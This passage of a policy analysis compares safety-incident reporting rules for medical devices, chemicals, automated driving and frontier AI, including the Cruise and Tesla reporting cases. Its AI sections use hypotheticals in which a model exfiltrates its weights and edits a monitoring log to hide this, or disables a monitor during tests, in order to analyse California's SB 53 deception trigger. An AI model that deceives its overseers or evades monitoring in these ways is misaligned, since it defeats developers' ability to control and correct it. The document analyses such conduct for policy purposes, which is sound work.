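Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its reports were not delayed customer complaints. After an inspection in March 2020, the company had reviewed two million service records dating back to 2018 and reported what it found. This explains the delay but doesn't excuse it, because under the device rule a repair technician's knowledge counts as the manufacturer's. If a service record from 2018 described a reportable malfunction, the time limit for reporting it began in 2018. Still, a company that searches its old records and dates the findings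 honestly will look worse in a study like this than one that never searches them.

Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, 7 percent of all those in the study. Its manufacturer filed them all in the month it recalled the device, though it had been sending other reports on time throughout. In an interview for AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said the pattern suggests that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information," though perhaps not for nefarious reasons. They may have been checking the facts, but the rule doesn't allow extra time for that.

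The study can't show why the reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. It relies on dates the manufacturers supplied. If the pump maker had written that it learned of the failure on October 1, its October 20 report would have counted as on time. MAUDE doesn't indicate which reports were due within five work days, so some reports that passed the 30-day test may also have been late. The study also could not include events that manufacturers never reported.

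Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA make the date of the manufacturer's knowledge a required field, publish a list of the worst offenders, and send warning letters backed by enforcement. Requiring the date would cost very little, and surprisingly, the FDA accepted 685,094 reports without a usable one. Enforcement needs staff, and the agency laid off about 180 employees of its device center in February 2025, though it later took some of them back. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mainly on the staff who monitor devices already on sale, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new devices.

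*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information.

### The foam in Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 Philips began a recall that eventually covered more than 15 million breathing machines. Most treated sleep apnea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night, and others were ventilators. The polyurethane foam that muffled the motor could break down, and patients could then inhale particles or gases from it.

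In April 2021, Philips counted about 30 complaints that its subsidiary Respironics had received of crumbling foam in Trilogy ventilators from 2014 to 2017, and about 80 concerning other machines, according to MedTech Dive. A test in April 2016 found that foam from a returned machine had become brittle and that its polymer was breaking apart. RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics* reports that inspectors counted at least 14 tests, assessments or incidents from 2016 on that had made the company aware of problems with the foam or its emissions. Philips had not changed the design or taken corrective action in response.

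The inspectors found that another Philips company had started a maintenance procedure because of early complaints about the foam. When they asked Respironics what else it had done about those complaints, it gave them an email about the procedure. FDA (2021) recorded no further investigation, risk analysis or design review. Respironics had also not told the FDA about a correction it had made to some machines in the field.

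A device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. Almost anyone can see that a pump that stops silently meets this test. When foam sheds particles into a sleeping patient's air, someone has to work out what the particles do to the lungs. A company that never does this analysis can keep treating each complaint as a maintenance problem. The device rule relies less on a firm's own conclusions than the car-defect law does, but it still relies on them when the kind of harm is unfamiliar.

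TGA's *Concise Statement* (2025), the Australian regulator's court filing against Philips companies, similarly alleges that Respironics knew or should have known by June 2019 that the foam could degrade and harm patients, but did no adequate risk analysis until around early 2021.

Philips disputes how much the complaints show. FDA inspectors searched the company's records back to 2008 and found 222,000 complaints about particles and other contaminants that it had not formally investigated, according to Citeline's *Damning FDA-483*. Philips's chief executive objected that the search was very broad (Citeline's *‘A Very Broad Search’*). The objection is reasonable, since a keyword search would presumably also catch complaints about household dust, but it doesn't apply to the 14 tests and incidents, which were specifically about the foam and its emissions.

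Once Philips started reporting, it filed more than 90,000 reports between April 2021 and October 2022, about 70,000 of them in the last six months of that period. Philips' *Respironics field action FAQ* (2023) correctly notes that 93 percent were malfunctions without serious injury, and that the 260 reports of deaths do not prove the foam killed anyone. The surge is also weak evidence of when the foam began to fail, because a recall prompts customers to look inside their machines.

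It is still unclear how much harm the foam did. In 2022 the FDA's device center thought there was enough evidence to find that the recalled machines posed an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Philips has since argued that its later tests showed the sleep apnea machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) adds that further tests requested by the FDA in October 2023 confirmed the earlier results, and that tests of the ventilators continue. But if Philips had sent the FDA the complaints and test results it had in 2016, the agency could have asked for such tests five years before the recall.

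### A database that doctors could not see

Philips kept information from the FDA. For about two decades, the FDA itself kept millions of device reports from everyone else.

In the late 1990s, the FDA received thousands of device reports every month and had about 15 people to review them. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told KFF Health News for *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing." The agency therefore began to exempt some manufacturers from filing individual reports on familiar problems. They could instead send a spreadsheet, usually every quarter, which reviewers could check for new problems or sudden increases. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting.

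Shuren says in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 of these exemptions from 1997 on. The manufacturers that used them were obeying the law, but the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, and few people outside the agency knew they existed. Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, said he had never heard of the program.

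Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1 percent of the total, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database.

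The exemptions also distorted trends in reported problems. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and about 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Someone who didn't know about the exemption might have thought the staples had become much more dangerous.

KFF Health News exposed the program in March 2019. The FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions that June and released the old spreadsheets, which contain more than six million records. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million separate incidents after removing duplicates, including 2.4 million for blood glucose meters and nearly half a million for breast implants. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* estimated that the release roughly doubled the number of public device reports.

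The spreadsheets also listed 176 deaths. The program's rules excluded deaths, except for some cardiac arrests in patients with long-implanted heart valves, and 59 of the 176 did not fit that exception. The FDA said it normally followed up on such entries with the manufacturer, but companies appeared to have corrected only eight of the 59.

Kessler's idea was sensible, because reviewers did not need to read 10,000 nearly identical descriptions of a jammed stapler, and a spreadsheet makes a sudden increase easier to spot. There was much less reason to keep the summaries secret. FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that MAUDE could not accept their format, but the agency was still able to post them as ordinary data files in 2019. Secrecy also removed a check on the FDA's judgment. The agency had tens of thousands of stapler reports for years, yet it began its review of stapler safety only after the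 press coverage, and it moved staplers into a higher-risk category in 2021.

Manufacturers can still bundle some reports under a successor program, which covers only malfunctions, for about 5,600 device types (87 percent of all types). The summaries now appear in MAUDE, but a summary of 156 malfunctions is a single entry that notes the number, so a careless reader will count it as one malfunction. The FDA had also granted separate reporting exemptions for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Under one, a maker of pelvic mesh filed a single public injury report and attached a spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 injuries.

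### Reports that nobody needed

The volume of reports that worried Kessler has grown. The FDA's public files hold about 53,000 device records for 1999 and 2.9 million for 2025, or more than 11,000 per working day.

Drug trials have had a similar problem. A company testing an unapproved drug must quickly tell the FDA about serious and unexpected reactions. Patients in cancer trials are often very ill, and many will have a blood clot or an infection whatever drug they take. Companies used to report large numbers of these events one at a time. In 2010 the FDA changed the rule so that companies should send an urgent report only if there was evidence that the drug had caused the event. One case of a rare type of liver failure might be enough. For a common event such as a heart attack, the company was supposed to compare patients who got the drug with those who did not, and report if the event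 was more frequent in the drug group.

The change did not work as the agency had hoped. In 2015 Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited a random sample of 160 urgent reports from cancer trials and judged only 22 (14 percent) informative. Drug companies, like the cautious chemical companies of 1978, had more to fear from leaving something out than from reporting too much.

The FDA issued draft guidance in December 2015 that encouraged companies to have a committee review the accumulated results of their trials, and replaced it with another draft in 2021. In 2024 it told companies to start filing many of these reports as structured electronic data by April 2026. That makes the reports easier to sort but not more informative. Companies will probably go on over-reporting until the FDA convinces them that it will not punish a reasonable decision to leave an event out.

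### Chemical notices that EPA did not post

EPA receives far fewer reports than the FDA, but it stopped publishing them for a while. It normally posts section 8(e) notices in ChemView, its public chemical database. In November 2021 The Intercept reported that EPA had received at least 1,240 notices since January 2019 and posted only one. The agency resumed posting in early 2022.

The companies had done what the law required, so this failure was entirely EPA's. It mattered because one company's notice can protect another company's workers. If the maker of the glue hardener reported malformed rat pups in 2019, a factory buying the same chemical from another supplier would have found nothing about them in ChemView.

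Companies now send the EPA more notices of substantial risk than they did a few years ago. The agency's 2026 request to continue collecting them, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, gives an average of 552 a year for 2022 to 2024, up from the agency's previous estimate of 343. The EPA received 25,222 initial notices from 1977 to mid-December 2025, about two-fifths of them through the audit amnesty of the 1990s.

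Only about 35 companies a year send these notices, an average of 16 each. EPA says nearly all come from large and medium-sized companies, which can afford toxicity tests. This is plausible and fits Wagner's complaint that the law lets most firms avoid research. It also means that a lack of notices about a chemical is weak evidence that it is safe.

EPA expects its staff to spend about seven hours on each electronic notice, including the initial review, processing and answering questions. That comes to just under 4,000 hours a year in total, or roughly the work of two full-time employees. The companies spend about 50 hours on each notice. EPA screens every notice to decide which chemicals deserve a closer look, but the screening does not consider what else scientists know about the chemical or how many people are exposed to it, so a later assessment has to do that.

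### What the public can see now

EPA's policy is to post a notice in ChemView without further warning to the company, unless the company claims some of the information is confidential. In that case, the company must also supply a version EPA can publish. The notices have no standard format, but since 2023 EPA has required templates for many of the studies companies attach.

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven older systems that together handled about six million reports a year. AEMS publishes drug reports as they come in, instead of every quarter. The FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (August 18, 2026) still described MAUDE, the FDA's older device database, as working and updated monthly.

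Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers, warns that patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers will find it easier to search the reports and may misread them. Misreading is a real risk because, as the FDA says, the reports can't be used to calculate how often a device fails. Many failures go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people use the device. But missing reports misled Kwazneski when he searched for stapler failures, and a warning label on the database would not have helped him.

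AEMS does not change the reporting deadlines. If the pump maker waits until October to report a failure it learned of in March, AEMS cannot publish the report before October.

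## Automated driving: the crash-reporting order, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 many new cars could steer and brake for themselves while the driver watched, and a few test vehicles could drive with nobody at the wheel. Manufacturers could change how these cars drove by sending them new software. NHTSA's existing rules were too slow to keep up with such changes. A carmaker had to report a defect only after deciding that one existed, and its early-warning data could reach the agency almost four months after a complaint. By then, a company that updated its software every week would have released more than a dozen newer versions.

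Before the order, NHTSA learned of some crashes from sources that its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes as limited and inconsistent from one manufacturer to another. The order, issued on June 29, 2021, required companies to report individual crashes, the most serious within a day.

The reporting duty comes from an agency order rather than a statute or regulation. The car-safety law lets NHTSA demand reports from "any person" by order, without first publishing a draft for comment. The agency served this order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). This procedure was quick, but the order binds only the companies NHTSA has served, and the duty expires after three years unless the agency renews it.

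### Which crashes count

The order covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. This second group includes the systems in robotaxis and in prototypes with a safety driver on board.

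NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, so if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the van behind it swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator may have to report the crash.

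A crash must be reported only if the system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. If a driver-assistance system hands control back to the driver and the car hits a pedestrian 12 seconds later, the carmaker must report the crash even though a human was driving. Without this margin, a company could leave out every crash in which its system switched off just before the impact.

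The deadline depends on the damage and the type of system:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an inflated air bag, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 calendar days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
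| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company has notice of it, meaning information from any source and in any form, verified or not. A newspaper article is enough, so this test is stricter than the one for early-warning data. The order does not require the company to investigate further, but the company must update its report on a serious crash if it learns something new. It may leave blanks in the report until then.

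NHTSA publishes the reports, though a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objected to keeping the written account confidential, because researchers often rely on it to find out what happened. A company has to mark the specific words it wants hidden, which should discourage it from hiding everything.

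### Three amendments and a renewal

The order's first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The second took effect in May 2023. It introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed its requirements. Since June 16, 2025, companies have had five days, instead of one, to report even a death. They no longer have to send a second report on the tenth day, file a monthly report when nothing has happened, or repeat what another company has already reported. Most of these cuts seem harmless. Consumer Reports was more worried that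 the amendment did little about companies that failed to report crashes.

The current version of the order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs permission from the White House budget office to collect the reports. Without that permission, companies may not have to report. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA asked for another three. It had received 14 comments, many proposing changes, but decided to leave the order as it was. It is unclear whether the budget office has approved the renewal. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which could apply to every company that fits its description and would not have to expire.

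### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped but did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical problems, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise filed its one-day report that afternoon. The form asked for "post-crash details," but Cruise left out everything the car did after it first stopped. Its ten-day report on October 11 left out the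 same information.

NHTSA had the whole video by then, because Cruise had sent it a copy on October 3. The dragging became public on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and described what the car had done. Cruise corrected its report to NHTSA on November 3. It also recalled all 950 of its cars (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*). By January it had lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024).

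Cruise's written report left out that its robotaxi had moved off with a person underneath, although the company sent NHTSA a video showing this the same day. Cruise still accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. The omission mattered regardless of what NHTSA had seen, because the public gets the report but not the video. Anyone searching the published reports for similar incidents would have missed this one.

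In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It had left one report incomplete for 31 days and the other for 23, which at the current maximum of $27,874 a day would bring a penalty of about the same amount. Cruise paid close to the maximum for those two reports, while DuPont had paid less than 4 percent of its own maximum. The settlement also covered Cruise's earlier reports, four of which it had to amend. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Losing its California permits surely cost Cruise far more than the $2 million in penalties.

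NHTSA also used its settlement with Cruise to get information that the general order does not require. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many cars it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code, its important software updates, and any traffic violations it knew its cars had committed, even if police issued no ticket. Cruise has since shut down, so NHTSA could not have learned much from these reports.

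### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) repeats this explanation without endorsing it.

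NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, lists more than 120 late reports. It asks when Tesla first had notice of each crash and, for some, when an employee first found out. These dates could be far apart. If a faulty part stopped a car from transmitting its data, Tesla might not have known about the crash. If the data reached Tesla but nobody looked at it, the company seems to have had notice from the day it arrived, since the order's definition of notice includes "vehicle reports" and does not require a person to have read them.

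In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla does with complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not confirm, and why it did not report a crash that killed four people and had appeared in a newspaper. Under the order, an allegation of a crash is enough to require a report. In the first version of the letter, two weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked for a list of every reportable crash that Tesla knew of from customers' claims and had not reported. The agency dropped that request from the revised letter, though the list would have been the quickest way to find out how many crashes were missing.

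Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. A year later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty. If 120 reports were each 90 days late, the daily fines would total about $300 million, so the $139 million cap for a related series of violations would apply. Honda, which also blamed its data systems, paid $70 million.

### Why the totals do not rank safety

By August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of the more than 2,600 crash reports on driver-assistance systems, according to heise's *US authority investigates*. Tesla also has the most cars with these systems on American roads, and the order does not require companies to report how many they have sold or how far people drive them. The count therefore does not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous.

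Tesla's cars can also send crash data to the company over the air. A maker whose cars cannot do this may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and only if the owner mentions that the system was on. Suppose two companies sell cars with driver assistance:

| In one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the trigger | 300 | 60 |
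| Share the company learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 285 | 12 |
| Reports per 100 million miles | 28.5 | 12 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 30 | 60 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile as Company A's, but A files about 24 times as many reports, and more than twice as many per mile. NHTSA could solve part of the problem by asking for mileage, as it did with Cruise, but it would also need to know how many crashes each company misses. Even the last row would not show which system is more dangerous if A's customers mostly used theirs on highways and B's used theirs in cities.

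Company B has little reason to install better equipment, because its reports could rise from 12 to 57 without its cars becoming any more dangerous. Similarly, a firm that would have to report a bad test result has little reason to run the test.

The comparison is easier for robotaxis because the operator owns the cars and records nearly everything they do, so it should know about almost every crash. The main missing data is the mileage.

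The reports are much better for finding individual crashes that deserve a closer look. NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. Several reports of the same system hitting the same kind of object would justify an investigation, however many miles the system had driven.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

Like the drug rule, the order doesn't require a company to judge cause or risk. The company only has to know that a car hit something and that the system had recently been on. Cruise could leave out part of what happened, but it could not plausibly claim it had nothing to report.

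The order requires no report when a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and narrowly misses a child, because there was no crash. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several cities, has stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. Reports of the behavior had continued after a software update. Blocking an ambulance can also lead to a death without a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

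In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three videos from social media. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts no crashes among about 1,000 cars. Tesla presumably has records of how fast its robotaxis drive past schools, but NHTSA heard about the alleged speeding from a member of the public.

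In May 2026, NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, and said it could also learn of problems from complaints and the press. The number of reports could be large. When NHTSA closed its investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it noted that the company had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. Someone would also have to define a near miss, which would bring back the judgment that the order avoids.

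A short list of specific violations would avoid most of these difficulties. Passing a school bus that has its stop sign out is about as easy to define as a crash, and a robotaxi's cameras will usually have recorded it. NHTSA estimates that the present order takes companies 19,208 hours a year in total, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. That burden is small enough that NHTSA could also ask robotaxi operators to report their mileage and a few kinds of traffic violation.

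## Frontier AI: the reporting rules written from 2024 to 2026

Serious incidents involving an AI model can happen without hurting anybody at the time. For example, the model may deceive the people supervising it, or a thief may copy it. Legislators who began writing reporting rules for AI developers in 2024 had to decide whether developers should report such incidents at once or only after somebody was hurt.

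### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to report some risks before anyone was hurt. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Inside Global Tech, a developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general about an "AI safety incident." This meant an event that increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

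*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds of events that could require a report: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, unauthorized use of a model to cause a critical harm, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and the theft or leak of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a spy stole the weights, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within three days, even if the spy had not yet used them.

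*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much longer list. Developers would report the results of their risk assessments, harms their models had caused, near misses, and evidence that a model could deceive people, seek power or help develop weapons. Most of these would be hazard reports. An existing public database held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI, but it did not cover near misses or risks that developers expected.

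Kolt and colleagues wanted information about risks to go to governments, other developers and independent experts. If one company finds that its model can fool a common type of monitor, its competitors need the warning at least as much as a government does. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, which would give each company a reason to take part. Details of how companies train their models would go only to governments, though Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that these details overlap with the information about risks.

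Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces part of the message.

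Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, how the state should regulate such models. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended requiring developers to report adverse events and letting users report them voluntarily. It also compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking, and warned that a capable model might learn to get around its developer's oversight. It therefore called for oversight of internal testing as well as released products.

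### Who must report under SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law applies to any frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later training of the same model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

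AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, shows that a critical safety incident can be any of four things:

| Incident | Harm required | An event that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | A spy copies the weights but has not yet used them |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm that results from it | A model helps a man plan a nerve-gas attack, and police arrest him before he makes any gas |
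| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A model openly copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides a small bug from the engineer who asked it for code |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user. It is unclear whether a smaller disaster of the same type counts. If an unsupervised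 model mounts a cyberattack that could have cost $3 billion but costs only $40 million, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized.

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The developer may never learn that its stolen model was involved in a death, because it is unlikely to know how the thief uses the model. The law's whistleblower protections define a critical safety incident more broadly and include thefts that lead to property damage. A theft of weights that costs a bank $5 million but injures no one therefore counts as a critical safety incident under the whistleblower protections, but the developer has no duty to report it.

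### The deception trigger

A developer must report deception by a model even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the event meets every part of a long definition. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its software. The model is not allowed to send files outside the company, and a monitoring program checks a log of everything the model does. The model sends part of its weights to an outside server and edits the log to hide the transfer.

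The duty to report applies only if the model used "deceptive techniques," which clearly include editing the log. If the model had sent the weights openly, the developer would have no duty to report, even though it would have lost just as much control over them.

The deception must also be against the developer, so a model that lies to a customer or tricks a website's operator does not meet this test. The purpose of the deception must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as it is here. A model that falsely tells an engineer it has finished a task has deceived its developer but has not necessarily undermined any control.

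A developer must report a model's deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. Without this exception, the duty would discourage developers from running tests that tempt a model to deceive them. But the exception covers only tests for "this behavior." If a model edits a log during a test of its hacking skills, the developer should not be able to use the exception unless the test was also meant to check whether the model would deceive its developer.

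Finally, the model must have acted in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." The developer has to judge whether a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. The law does not define "materially" or specify what to compare the risk with. One engineer might think that a model that can send out its own weights and hide the evidence is obviously more dangerous than anyone had thought. Another might point out that the copy was incomplete and that the model was only trying to free up disk space.

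DuPont had a similar opportunity to explain away its PFOA findings, but it had to contend with detailed EPA guidance on what "substantial risk" meant. SB 53 doesn't direct any agency to write such guidance. Its trigger is also harder to meet than Section 8(e)'s, because the behavior must demonstrate an increased risk, not just reasonably support the conclusion that there is one.

### What a report contains, and when it is due

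A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to identify the model involved, the cause of the incident or the developer's response. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, a company must update its report on a serious crash.

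Under SB 53, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule shortens the deadline but does not add to the kinds of incident that must be reported. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the example of a developer that detects its model's role in developing a bioweapon. But if nobody has released the weapon, the case does not clearly fit any of the law's four kinds of incident, so SB 53 does not seem to require the developer to report it.

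The law also does not specify whose discovery starts the reporting period. Suppose an engineer notices the edited log on March 1, the security team confirms on March 10 that the model edited it, and a safety committee decides on April 5 that the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The report could be due on March 16, March 25 or April 20. The device rule would settle the question by treating any employee's knowledge as the company's, but SB 53 has no rule on imputed knowledge.

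### Who sees the reports, and what silence costs

Developers and the public can file reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but may ignore those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

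The public will get only an annual report of anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027. Keeping some details secret is reasonable, since a description of how a model evaded its monitor could help another model do the same. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers only about five to eight companies. With so few, Cal OES may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to avoid identifying them.

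The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. In 2005, DuPont paid more than $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, including the outside testers developers often hire to look for dangerous behavior. The law offers whistleblowers no financial awards like the one NHTSA gave Kim Gwang-ho.

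### Summaries of risks from internal use

SB 53's closest equivalent to a hazard report is a separate duty on large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. A summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

These summaries could include findings that no incident report would. Suppose in January a developer runs a test designed to tempt its model into deception, and the model disables a monitor in 12 of 200 trials. The developer would not have to file an incident report, because the test is exempt from the deception trigger and nobody is hurt. But if the result goes into an assessment of the model's internal use, the state should receive a summary of that assessment by spring. The model might still be unreleased and unknown to the public.

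The law leaves most of the important decisions to the developer, including which tests to run, how many trials are enough and what result would be alarming. The developer also writes the summary, and could report only that it assessed the risk and found it low, without mentioning the 12 trials. Cal OES has no express right to demand the full assessment. A developer could also choose to report once a year, provided that schedule is "reasonable", and the January result might then not reach the state until December.

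The word "any" creates another gap, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The published framework partly closes this gap. It must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer can be fined for not following it. A developer that promises a thorough assessment every quarter must therefore carry one out, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements to solve this problem.

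Under SB 53, an AI developer can wait to report its findings until it has decided what they mean. GM's consent order closed a similar gap by requiring a list of every safety issue under consideration.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. As Willkie (2025) describes it, the bill required developers to disclose each "safety incident" within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including the theft of weights, even if they caused no injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California, so the original, broad trigger never applied.

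The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The main differences are in how the states administer the duty:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
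|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or one the developer sets | Three months, or one the office agrees to | Three months, or one the agency agrees to |
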